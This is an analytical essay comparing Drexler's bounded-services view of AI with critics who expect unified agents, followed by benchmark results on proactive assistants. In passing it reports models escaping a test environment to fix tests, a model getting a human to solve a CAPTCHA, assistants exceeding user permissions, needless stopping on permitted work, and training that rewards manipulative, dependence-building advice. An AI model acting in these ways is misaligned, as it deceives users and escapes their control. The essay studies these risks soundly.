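Drexler warned in his report that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, just as evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler systems. He recommended studying how to design stable and transparent systems of services, and studying agents so that developers would know what to look out for. He expected perverse interactions among services to be routine, and thought researchers would learn to handle them through experience. That is reassuring about failures that people notice, but a briefing service that slowly becomes more alarming, and therefore more widely read, may never appear to have failed.

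His other main reservation is about advice. Suppose the assistant sends a message *m* recommending an action *a*. The buyer follows the recommendation with probability q(m). The result is worth V(a) if she does and V₀ if she doesn't. Developers could score the message in either of two ways:

- **By its expected result:** q(m) × V(a) + (1 − q(m)) × V₀
- **By the expected result if she follows it:** V(a)

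If changing suppliers is worth $1,000 to her and staying is worth nothing, a fair account that persuades her half the time scores $500 on the first measure. An alarming account that persuades her 90% of the time scores $900, so a system trained on this measure will learn to alarm her. Both accounts score $1,000 on the second measure, because once she has changed suppliers, the value of the change doesn't depend on how likely she was to make it. Drexler favoured the second measure because it removes the reward for manipulation. But it doesn't penalise manipulation, so it wouldn't correct an alarming style that came from somewhere else, such as the training text.

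Companies might not choose either measure. Drexler observed that if developers compete and judge success by demand for their systems' output, their incentives become perverse, because the most appealing advice will often be harmful. The danger seems greater for proactive products, since a question-answering system can flatter only the people who consult it, while a proactive assistant also chooses what to raise and when. Bounded services offer little protection against this, because each can stay within its limits while the company trains the detector on the wrong score.

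### Would a single system do it better?

Rohin Shah, who wrote a summary sympathetic to much of the report, doubted that services would stay competitive. He expected them to arrive first because structured systems need less computing power, but he thought a monolithic agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. As evidence, he cited end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result without designing the intermediate steps. This approach had beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language processing.

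Shah later argued, more carefully, that for any task, an end-to-end system with enough data, computing power and model capacity outperforms a structured one on the kind of cases it trained on, and that harder tasks need more of all three. At any time, structured systems would therefore perform the most complex tasks, while end-to-end systems took over the easier ones. He expected this pattern to last until AI was somewhat past human level.

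Drexler replied to Shah by email that developers can't train a broad set of tasks end to end, because it involves many different chains of work. He thought fields such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning had few direct links, so separate competencies that many systems can reuse would be more flexible. Shah suspected that the links seemed sparse only because human minds are limited, but didn't know how to argue for this further, and neither of them had decisive evidence.

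In the buyer's case, end-to-end training would adjust all four services together according to whether she liked the briefing. The detector might learn to prefer needs that the worker handles well, and the briefings might improve. But the list of possible needs could become a string of numbers that no developer can read, making it harder to tell why the assistant had started a piece of work. Shah expected integration to make systems more opaque in this way, though he thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would remain specialised for bounded tasks. Merging the services would therefore be evidence against Drexler's modular design, but not yet evidence of a unified agent.

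Shah also answered Gwern's point that agents can improve their own thinking. He argued that separate services can improve a service by selecting its training data or designing its successor, so it does not need to improve itself. Shah still agreed with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a broader case in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He argued that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also argued that because services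 would need many of the same faculties, it would be more efficient to put those faculties in one system, especially one that could pick up new tasks without retraining. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

Even if services came first, Ngo expected them to converge on something like a single agent. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It then consolidates its services into one system, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models. The scenario also fits an exception in Drexler's argument. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless more powerful people lost trust in them and forced them out,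 which a company's board can do.

Ngo also worried about the service that coordinates the others. The briefing design needs only a clock and a fixed order, but an assistant that may respond to any need in the buyer's life needs something to decide which services to use and to follow long plans through. That coordinator would need broad knowledge and might itself be directed toward a goal, so the objection becomes stronger as the assistant's remit widens. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case the disagreement is again about whether the divided version can compete.

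Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked Shah why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Shah first answered that both would be bounded, so the combination wouldn't seek resources or resist interference the way many people expect an agent with long-term goals to. Dai objected that a plan for curing cancer could include deceiving anyone who might stop it. Shah conceded this, but thought dangerous aims would be easier to deal with in a plan than in the service that wrote it, because people or other services can inspect a plan. This advantage disappears if the developer removes the inspection to save time.

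### How tempting are broad goals?

McCluskey returned to the subject in 2022 on his blog, Bayesian Investor, because he found both Drexler and his critics persuasive. He accepted that intelligence and broad goals are separate, and that intelligence is harder to build. That left the question of whether developers would see reasons to add broad goals.

He imagined founding a company called Peter's Paleo Pizza. At first he makes every decision and the cooks follow his recipes exactly. With a few hundred employees, he can still control policy, though this takes most of his attention. With thousands, he has to let people decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health. The company is then at least weakly an agent, although he could still forbid it to spend more than a few percent of its resources on long-term development. If he wants a still larger empire, he stops managing and invests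 in many companies, rewarding those that maximise future profits, and he hardly checks how much they spend on improving themselves.

No one in this story wants a dangerous agent, but the owner widens the goals a little each time supervision becomes too much work. A busy person might come to treat an assistant the same way. The analogy is imperfect because human employees have their own ambitions and AI services may not. But it shows how the effort of supervision can push people toward broader goals even when a service with narrow goals works well.

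McCluskey was less worried about some of Gwern's examples. A trading program can learn before it is deployed, then react to patterns in numbers regardless of what they represent. Separate software can improve it later. He thought this would usually earn as much as telling an AI to maximise returns over many years, and he wouldn't trust a human-level AI to tell a sound investment from one that would eventually collapse. Chess reassured him less, because human involvement did eventually become a liability there. He saw services as a stopgap that could provide more time.

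He replied to Ngo's claim that human-readable modules can't compete by saying that they are sometimes easier to debug and build on, but he wasn't willing to bet that this would be enough. He expected human-level services to arrive between a few months and a decade before human-level systems with broad goals, assuming that the leading developers were fairly responsible. He described the post as mostly an attempt to clarify his intuitions, so the range is better read as a sign of his uncertainty than as a forecast.

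### Drexler after language models

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but the language models that appeared after 2019 could each provide many. In his 2023 restatement, he admitted that this significantly weakened his argument about complexity (premise 3), though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

Drexler believed the rest of the model held up well. General ability made it easier to create specialised services, because developers could adapt one model to many roles through further training or instructions. Language models also supplied the predictive models of human approval that premise 4 calls for. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* likewise credits him with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as one. He expected the services that deal directly with people to become the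 functional equivalent of general agents that do what people want. A customer might not be able to tell such a service from a general agent by using it. Drexler thought the services would fail less severely than a unified agent because their goals would be bounded and spread across many components.

Drexler has continued the argument in his newsletter, AI Prospects. In November 2025 he published an essay there as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, a title he later said drops important qualifiers. He revised it in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. In it he describes current systems as having "responsive agency", meaning that they apply intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. Animals must act to survive, but AI systems "can respond without initiating". Initiative is therefore optional, and a company can add it by running the system on a timer and giving it a role.

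The essay also puts much more emphasis on the reservation about appealing advice. Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people selected for being useful and pleasing. He now worries most that AI will become extremely good at pleasing people, at the expense of their judgement and independence.

For large undertakings, Drexler proposes that competing AI systems draft plans, people choose among them with AI advice, and other systems carry out bounded tasks while monitors report problems. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, another essay in the series, he maintains that so-called agentic workflows already organise behaviour around tasks rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, which is relevant to Ngo's worry about the coordinator, describes models that direct more specialised agents and remarks that "even being a generalist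 becomes a specialized role". But calling coordination a specialised role doesn't limit how far ahead the coordinator plans or what it may use.

The overnight briefing departs from Drexler's proposal in one respect. He has a person choose before anything consequential happens, whereas the approval predictor lets work begin on a guess about what the buyer would choose. For read-only research, a wrong guess wastes little more than some computing and a minute of her time at breakfast. If a company used the same predictor to decide which emails to send, the prediction would replace her consent.

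Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs stay bounded. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such agents are inevitable. But Gwern's claim is about what people will tend to choose, and a company that can build the four services separately may still earn more by merging them.

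## Kinds of initiative, and what each would show

It is hard to tell from a company's marketing whether it has merged its services. The company may call an assistant proactive because a timer starts it, because it predicts what its user needs, or because it acts without asking permission. Researchers use the word just as loosely. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) lists robotics papers that apply it to timing an action, opening a conversation, offering extra information, asking questions, and doing tasks that someone will need done later.

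"Initiative" can also mean resourcefulness. If Anyone Builds It argues that language models already take initiative, citing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix broken tests and another that got a human to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out). Each model was working on an assigned task, and only its methods were surprising. The buyer's overnight briefing differs because nobody requested it, though its methods are ordinary.

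It helps to ask five separate questions about a system:

- **Trigger:** What starts a piece of work? It could be a request, a clock, an event, or a need the system has inferred.
- **Goal source:** Did the principal state the goal, does it follow from a standing goal, did the system infer it, or is it the system's own?
- **Reach:** Can the system only read and report, can it make changes that someone can undo, or can it take consequential actions such as signing a contract?
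- **Persistence:** What remains after a task ends? It could be nothing, some facts, a set of preferences, an unfinished plan or a goal.
- **Breadth:** How many domains does one system cover, and does it weigh one against another?

Starting work without a request concerns only what triggers the work, which is easy to confuse with where the goal comes from. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh et al., 2025) distinguishes AI systems for creative work that anticipate what an existing goal requires from those that suggest or initiate new goals. The review added the second category to an earlier classification of robots, which covered only machines that helped people achieve what they already wanted. An assistant that finds the buyer a cheaper train to her Tuesday meeting in Leeds is serving her goal, but one that starts looking for a supplier closer to home, so that she can stop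 going to Leeds, has a goal she never gave it.

*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes a similar step, from predicting what a user might want to deciding what to do and how to proceed, as a move "from prediction to commitment". It links the added risk to persistent goals, irreversible actions and misaligned objectives. A system can have any one of these without the others, so it makes sense to ask about each separately.

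Persistence is the hardest kind of initiative to judge from outside, because an assistant's memory can mix facts with plans. It may remember a fact, such as the buyer's dislike of phone calls, or keep a plan to gradually move her away from a supplier. A note such as "ignored two warnings about this supplier, try stronger wording" is partly a fact about her and partly a plan for changing her mind.

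### Five hard cases

| | Trigger | Goal source | Reach | What persists | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoke alarm** | Smoke | Standing, fixed by the maker | Makes a noise | Nothing | One domain |
| **Spam filter** | Each incoming message | Standing, refined by examples | Usually reversible | Patterns from past mail | One domain |
| **Scheduled report** | Clock | Stated in full | Read-only | A template | One domain |
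| **Human secretary** | Any | Any | Consequential, within limits | Knowledge, plans and personal aims | Many, weighed together |
| **Assistant that reorders priorities** | Inferred need | Inferred, or its own | Read-only | A ranking that directs later work | Many, weighed together |

A smoke alarm can wake a household without being asked, and it would be odd to deny that this is initiative only because the device is simple. A sensor and a battery are enough to produce it. Connecting the alarm to a sprinkler would change what it can affect, but not how much initiative it has.

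The spam filter also acts without approval, and this sometimes matters, as when it hides a supplier's best quote. People accept this because confirming every decision would take about as long as sorting the mail by hand. The filter is a small agent in Karnofsky's terms, and people have dropped the approval step, as Gwern would expect, but the filter still only sorts mail.

A system needs more initiative to carry out an instruction that leaves more open. A report scheduled for every Monday takes hardly any, because a single request fixes the contents of the whole series. The overnight briefing may also run on a schedule, but the instruction "keep me prepared for meetings" leaves the system to choose the topic, sources and length.

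A good secretary has more initiative, reach and memory than any of the machines in the table. Secretaries also have careers, families and long-term plans, so they are unified agents who supply a bounded service during office hours. A long record of bounded tasks therefore doesn't show that whoever completed them has only bounded goals. The example also counts against treating broad initiative as dangerous in itself. Wages, law, reputation and affection all restrain a secretary, and none of the five questions covers them.

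The last case is invented. The buyer has ranked her priorities as cheaper packaging, then a second supplier, then the backlog of unpaid invoices. Her assistant notices that the firm may run out of cash in six weeks, moves the invoices to the top, and works on them every night. It sends no emails and spends no money, so it is a tool by Karnofsky's test. Yet it has changed the goal that guides all its later work, which is a larger step toward a unified agent than buying packing tape without permission.

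How large a step this is depends on why the assistant changed the ranking, which its behaviour doesn't reveal. The new ranking follows from a standing goal if the buyer had told the assistant to keep the firm solvent, but it is the assistant's own if she had told it only to follow her list. An outside observer would need to know her instructions, and perhaps how the developer trained the system, to tell which. It also matters whether the assistant tells her about the change, since she can reverse it only if she knows about it.

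### Much initiative with narrow goals, and the reverse

A bank's fraud monitor checks every card payment and blocks the suspicious ones. It may start work millions of times a day without a request, and it can leave a traveller unable to pay for dinner. Each time, its goal is to decide whether one payment is genuine, and the goal ends with that decision. Making the monitor faster or giving it more payments to check would increase how much unrequested work it does without broadening its goal.

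An adviser whose work always begins with the buyer's question has no initiative, but it can still have a long-term goal that extends across many domains. For example, its developer could train it to choose each answer for its effect on how much she will depend on the company over the next ten years. When she asked about tax, travel or her health, it would give a useful answer with a slight slant. A regulator who looked only for unrequested work would investigate the fraud monitor but not the adviser.

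Covering a single subject doesn't make a goal bounded either. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointing out, around 1990, that a machine could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Such a machine would cover one domain and might start only when someone asked for a game. It would be dangerous because its time and resources have no limit, so persistence and reach matter as well as breadth.

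### What the published scales leave out

Most scales of AI autonomy measure how much a person takes part once work has begun. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, and an observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper illustrates the levels with a single request about the economic impact of generative AI, keeping the model and tools the same and varying only the user's involvement.

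Their scale therefore has no place for work that nobody requested, and they define a user as whoever "issues an initial request for the agent's services". The overnight briefing fits only if the buyer's instruction from March counts as the request, or if the calendar program counts as the user, which their definition permits. Their example does include unprompted suggestions, but at the lowest level, where the agent watches the user browse and proposes search queries. An agent can thus show initiative while ranking low on autonomy.

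The test they propose has a similar gap. An evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks, first without help and then with increasing user involvement until it passes. The least involvement it needs determines its level. This is a sensible way to measure independence, but because the evaluator chooses the tasks, it can't show whether the agent would have found a task worth doing on its own.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is close to reach, and generality is close to breadth. None of the scales covers triggers, and a system's ability to generate its own goals appears only at the top of the goal-complexity scale, where the system can also handle everything at the lower levels. The scales therefore leave out a simple program that infers one small need and writes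 a page about it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that most evaluations of autonomy, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well a system performs rather than how independently it acts.

The efficacy scale exposes a problem with the idea of read-only research. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score a system from 0 to 5 based on how much impact it can have and the environment it works in. A system that only observes scores 0 in every environment. One with limited impact scores 2 if it affects the world through people who interpret its output and act on it. The briefing could score 0 or 2, depending on whether the buyer's decision at breakfast counts as one of its effects.

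Two scales from 2026 deal with initiative directly. One, in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026), separates acting without supervision from deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. It sorts coding agents into reactive, scheduled and situation-aware. A situation-aware agent monitors events continuously, may decide to stay silent, and learns from the developer's responses. It can notify the developer, ask a question or draft something, so an agent could reach this top level without permission to change working software. The scale covers triggers and part of persistence, but barely covers reach or where goals come from.

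*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the five questions. It classifies assistance by whether it concerns the current task, how far ahead it looks, what triggers it, when the computing happens, and whether the system prepares material, suggests something or executes it. It doesn't record who set the goal. Its longest horizon includes everything beyond the user's current working session, so a briefing for tomorrow and a plan for the next twenty years fall into the same category. The difference between those two may not matter for designing a helpful assistant, but it is largely what Gwern and Drexler disagree about.

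A one-dimensional scale loses even more information. *The New Social Image* (2026) describes a division of AI systems into reactive ones, which need user input, proactive ones, and autonomous ones, which act without confirmation. A driverless taxi waits for a passenger's request and then makes every driving decision itself, so it belongs at both ends of the scale.

### What the two positions predict

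Strictly speaking, Gwern's argument is only about reach. Predicting a unified agent requires a further claim, such as Ngo's that companies will consolidate their services. The table compares Gwern's argument, extended this way, with Drexler's position.

| | Market pressure leads to a unified agent | Services stay bounded | Would the answer separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | More work starts without a request | The same, since clocks and programs can call services | Hardly |
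| **Goal source** | Instructions become vaguer, and systems set more of their own goals | Systems infer goals from clients and check doubtful ones | Partly |
| **Reach** | Approval gates disappear, even for major decisions | Gates disappear for fast or routine decisions and remain for major ones | Yes, for major decisions |
| **Persistence** | Plans and goals carry over from task to task | Knowledge carries over, but goals end with the task | Yes, with access to the system's records |
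| **Breadth** | One system displaces many and makes trade-offs among domains | Many services remain, perhaps behind one interface | Yes, but not from the interface |

Both positions predict products that start work unasked, so the existence of such products does little to decide between them. The positions differ on approval gates, whether one system displaces many, and whether goals become broader and longer-term.

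**Approval gates.** If customers stop confirming purchases of packing tape, that would be consistent with both sides' views. It would be more informative if owners of small firms let assistants choose their main supplier or take out a loan, since Drexler expected people to keep making those strategic decisions.

An approval gate can also stay in place after people stop checking what they approve. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that operational pressure was turning the overseers into rubber stamps. Feng and colleagues worry that users who approve an agent's actions will also stop reviewing them carefully. If the buyer approves 400 proposals in a row at two seconds each, either the proposals are excellent or she has stopped reading them. A tester could find out by inserting a few bad proposals and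 checking whether she rejects them.

It also matters whether people only remove review of an agent's work or sometimes restore it. Oh and colleagues point out that a developer may let an agent edit test code freely while reviewing its changes to the application, then go back to reviewing the test code after repeated errors. Drexler's position fits a pattern in which people add and remove review as they learn what a system does well. If they steadily removed review whatever the error rate, that would fit market pressure better.

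**Displacement.** One app that replaces ten on the buyer's phone is little evidence of a single agent, because Drexler's report includes a service that coordinates the others behind "a seamless interface". He also argues that a group of services isn't equivalent to a single agent because a client can choose between competing services. This suggests testing whether the buyer can replace the research service with another company's, or have a rival check its work. If she can, the services are still separate in a way that matters. If removing one part leaves the rest unable to function, or if a single process decides how to divide her money and time among all her affairs, one system has displaced many.

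**Goals.** Drexler argues that practical tasks are naturally bounded in scope and duration, including the tasks of consulting users, choosing systems, monitoring quality and making upgrades. A popular product that accepts "grow my business" with no end date, chooses which domains this involves, and sets aside resources for later would be evidence against this view. One such product wouldn't be enough, because Drexler expected some people to build systems that pursue money without limit. He didn't expect ordinary competition to favour them.

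The outcome could also be mixed. Approval gates might disappear while thousands of separate services still do bounded tasks. Gwern would then be right that agents replace tools, and Drexler would be right that they needn't merge but wrong about strategic decisions.

### How much one observation is worth

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is on one view with how probable it is on another. Let M be the view that market pressure leads to a unified agent, S the view that services stay bounded, and E an observation. Then

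odds of M against S after E = odds before E × P(E | M) / P(E | S).

Suppose someone begins with even odds and treats these as the only two possibilities. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Observation | P(E \| M) | P(E \| S) | Ratio | Probability of M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proactive assistants go on sale** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| **No company sells one** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
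| **Gates on major decisions disappear** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 78% |
| **Those gates remain** | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 27% |

Although M predicted the launch of proactive assistants with near certainty, the launch raises the probability of M only from 50% to 54%, because S predicted it too. The disappearance of gates on major decisions raises the probability to 78%. M gave this a lower probability than the launch, but it is stronger evidence for M because S predicted otherwise.

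The launches did test the claim about market pressure, since M would have dropped to 20% if no company had sold a proactive assistant. But almost any view of the AI business would have led us to expect the launches.

With these numbers, one observation like the loss of the gates is stronger evidence than seven independent observations like the launches. Companies also copy one another, so ten launches in a year may amount to little more than one observation. A reader who thinks bounded services would lose their gates with probability 0.35 instead of 0.20 gets a ratio of 2 and ends at 67%. Writing such numbers down before looking at the market makes it harder to decide afterwards that one's own side had expected the result all along.

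### How either side could make itself untestable

The argument for agents becomes untestable if "agency" covers all automation. Gwern says there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and counts choices about data and computation as degrees of agency. That definition is reasonable in an argument about how systems learn, but in a forecast about products it would let a spam filter, a thermostat and a program that skips irrelevant words all count as confirmation. A useful forecast has to name the actions that people will hand over to AI.

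Gwern's qualifications also make the forecast hard to test. If customers keep their approval gates, a defender can reply that agents are still considerably worse, that regulation is preventing the change, or that the pressure exists but hasn't yet prevailed. Any of these may be true. To be testable, the forecast needs a date and a standard of quality. For example, it could be that most small firms will let assistants sign supply contracts within three years after the assistants start making fewer costly mistakes than the firms' own buyers.

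Drexler accuses his opponents of a "motte and bailey argument", in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and then returns to a bolder one. The modest claim is that an economy full of AI services will tend to accumulate resources, improve its technology and preserve itself. Drexler accepts this and calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow toward light. The bolder claim is that the economy therefore has a will of its own. Proactive products could invite the same mistake. If assistants as a group use more computing power and keep more customers each year, the growth may come from many companies improving many bounded products.

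Drexler's own position is at least as vulnerable. He writes that comprehensive services match general intelligence by definition, so anyone who thinks an agent could provide more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. This definition is so wide that a defender could describe a unified agent as a service that does everything. Ngo raised this worry in *Comments on CAIS*, where he called the notion of a service fuzzy. He observed that unless each service performs a specific, known task, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent.

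Drexler's report also presents services both as the way AI is developing and as the way developers ought to build it. If a unified agent appears, his defenders can say that developers ignored the advice. That reply is fair for a rare and reckless project, but it would be an evasion if ordinary companies routinely built unified agents, because Drexler claimed that competition gives companies little reason to do so.

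Drexler's definitions do limit what he can call a service. He says that not every action performs a service, and he thinks the language of goals better fits a system that serves no outside client. Suppose the buyer cancels her subscription and the assistant keeps working to improve her standing in the trade, using money it has set aside for this. It would have no client, deadline or fixed budget, and Drexler couldn't call it a service without giving up his own definition.

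## When help that nobody asked for is worth giving

Customers gain from unrequested work if the assistant guesses what they want correctly often enough to make up for its mistakes. The accuracy required depends on what the assistant does after guessing. A decision rule from the 1990s gives that accuracy as a number, and recent tests show roughly how close current systems come to it.

### Act, ask or stay silent

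The rule comes from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was working on LookOut, a program that ran inside the company's email software, Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting because of it. It then did nothing, asked the reader, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability).

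Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wants the help and another if she doesn't. A simpler version needs four quantities. Let p be the probability that she wants the help, B its benefit to her, C the cost of acting when she didn't want it, and k the cost of interrupting her with a question. If she answers correctly and the help loses nothing by waiting for her answer, the options are worth:

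- **Act:** pB − (1 − p)C
- **Ask:** pB − k
- **Stay silent:** 0

Asking is better than silence when pB > k, or p > k/B. Acting is better than asking when pB − (1 − p)C > pB − k, which simplifies to (1 − p)C < k, or p > 1 − k/C. The benefit cancels out because she gets the help she wants either way, so the choice between acting and asking depends on whether the risk of a mistake is worse than a certain interruption.

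Suppose B is 5 and k is 0.5 for the buyer. Her loss is 1 from an unwanted overnight briefing and 100 from an unwanted payment.

| | Ask rather than stay silent | Act rather than ask | Value of acting at p = 0.95 | Value of asking at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overnight research (C = 1)** | p above 0.10 | p above 0.50 | 4.70 | 4.25 |
| **Payment (C = 100)** | p above 0.10 | p above 0.995 | −0.25 | 4.25 |

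An assistant should do unrequested research if the user is at least slightly more likely than not to want it. It should make an unrequested payment only if it expects to be wrong less than once in 200 times. A company that followed these thresholds would offer unrequested research well before unrequested action, even with no regulation and no worries about unified agents. So a market full of assistants that only research and suggest is weak evidence that they will stay that way.

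The thresholds also change with circumstances. If the buyer's bank let her cancel any payment within a day, the harm from a wrong payment might fall from 100 to 5, and the threshold would fall from 0.995 to 0.90. If she were busy and the harm from an interruption rose from 0.5 to 1, asking about the briefing would never be better than writing it, but the threshold for payments would fall only to 0.99. Being busy therefore strengthens the case for acting unasked much more when a mistake would do little harm than when it would do a lot.

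Horvitz noticed that a user being busy can also be a reason not to act, because an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating. LookOut therefore waited before offering help, and waited longer after long messages, since people took longer to read those before turning to their calendars. It also did less when it couldn't work out the date of a meeting, displaying the likely week and leaving the rest to the user. An assistant could similarly fill in a payment and leave it unsent, which would save the buyer most of the work at very little risk.

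### How often the guess is right

Early systems made acceptable suggestions about half the time. In ProactiveBench, a 2024 test, models saw a record of someone's computer activity and proposed help, and an automatic judge trained on human verdicts accepted or rejected each proposal. The judge rejected 51.85% of the suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50.22% of those from a small model trained for the task, according to results reprinted in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026). With the numbers above, that is almost exactly the threshold for overnight research.

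Much of this error came from offering help at the wrong time. The same paper reports that adding a separate component to decide when to act reduced one small model's false-alarm rate from 61.84% to 42.68%. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that weighs the risks before offering help. Its false-alarm rate was 22.94%, and it still detected almost as many real needs.

Later tests require more than a suggestion. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a set of 1,000 test cases. Each contains about 80 invented emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to one office worker, with a problem hidden among them, such as a missed deadline. The model has to find the relevant documents, identify the problem, and choose the action that would resolve it from about 25 options. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40%. Three people given a version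 shortened to about 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text) averaged 71% on identifying the problem and 67% on choosing the action, so some cases are hard even for someone with the evidence in front of them.

A year later, *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) had models do the work as well. It simulated six months at a company and gave 17 models access to the email, chat, calendar and files of 44 employees. Each model first listed the tasks each employee still had to do on a given day, then did them in a fresh session. A program checked what had actually changed. In the table, precision is the share of listed tasks that were real, excluding items the model correctly marked as finished. Recall is the share of real tasks the model listed, and execution is its score on the tasks it found.

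| | Precision | Recall | Execution | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| **Grok 4.7** | 0.605 | 0.941 | 0.676 | 0.635 |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 0.904 | 0.989 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.321 | 0.503 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

The best models now find nearly all the work and list few tasks that aren't real. Their remaining failures are mostly in doing the work, especially in business systems, where they must change exactly the right records.

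Grok 4.7 came fourth overall even though about two in five of the tasks it raised were false alarms. The simulation carries out only the tasks that match real ones, so false alarms don't lower the final score. In Horvitz's terms, the test sets C to zero. Most of Grok's false alarms were requests that the employee had already answered. In a real office, acting on one could mean sending a supplier a second, different answer to a question the buyer had already settled.

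GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, found almost every task, but in 41% of its attempts it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked. Stopping counts as a failure because every change in the simulation is authorised in advance, whereas under Horvitz's rule it is often better to ask first when a mistake would do serious harm. Some of the stops were unnecessary, though. On three tasks about a risk register, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed all nine of its attempts. Other stops seem more reasonable. Models often stopped when two requests on the same day about the same account appeared to conflict, and a careful new employee might have done the same.

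*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on events in the simulated lives of 50 people. The models could search each person's records, then chose to remind, prepare, act or do nothing. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 of these responses and could accept doing nothing as the right choice. They accepted 72.88% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In nearly a third of those accepted responses, the model had done nothing. The annotators also accepted 72% of its interventions.

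In 61% of the rejected responses, the models helped too early or went too far. Among responses that annotators rejected even though the timing was right, Pei and colleagues found that about half of the reminders offered too little help, while three quarters of the actions exceeded what the person had authorised. In one scenario, the stored permission covered a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, but Claude Opus 5.5, which had read the same restriction, added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning.

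More reasoning doesn't necessarily stop models from offering unneeded help. In one example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), which uses records of real computer activity, a person had several browser tabs open. A model correctly predicted that the person needed no help when it was asked for a direct answer. When it reasoned step by step, it predicted that the person might want help because so many tabs could mean information overload. Looking things up seems to be more useful. In Pei and colleagues' data, annotators accepted 59% of reminders from models that had read something in the person's files or databases, compared with 41% of the rest. Adjusting for differences between models and situations reduced the gap to about nine percentage points.

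### Good work at the wrong time, or without permission

A person may want the result of an assistant's help and still object to how she got it. The simple rule doesn't cover this case, because it considers only whether she wants the help. In a study by Oh and colleagues, 30 students and professionals saw scenarios that included week-long logs of an assistant at work. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the assistant always to get confirmation before it adds a study session to the calendar. The assistant asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a sensible session in a free slot and tells the user afterwards.

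Across such logs, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, even though the work was correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant went back to respecting them. So for an action, p should be the probability that the user wants the assistant to do it *without asking*, which may be far lower than the probability that she wants it done. C should also include the later help she will turn down because she no longer trusts the assistant.

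Timing made an even larger difference. Participants accepted correct help 26.7% of the time when it competed with what the user was doing. They accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correcting in the morning. The second figure is probably too high, because they were judging an imaginary user's assistant and didn't have to make the corrections themselves. Still, it suggests people will tolerate a fair number of mistakes in a briefing prepared overnight.

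Current models are poor at judging how far to go. In a simulation by the same researchers, Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preference on this 52.4% of the time, and the other models between 39% and 51%. The models ran with reasoning switched off, but substantial gaps remained when the researchers turned it on for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI judges in the simulation still gave the strongest models fairly high marks for trust, and those marks tracked the quality of the work more closely than whether the model respected the user's wishes. A company that tests its assistant only with AI judges could easily miss the behaviour that makes customers turn it off.

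### What happens when people use them

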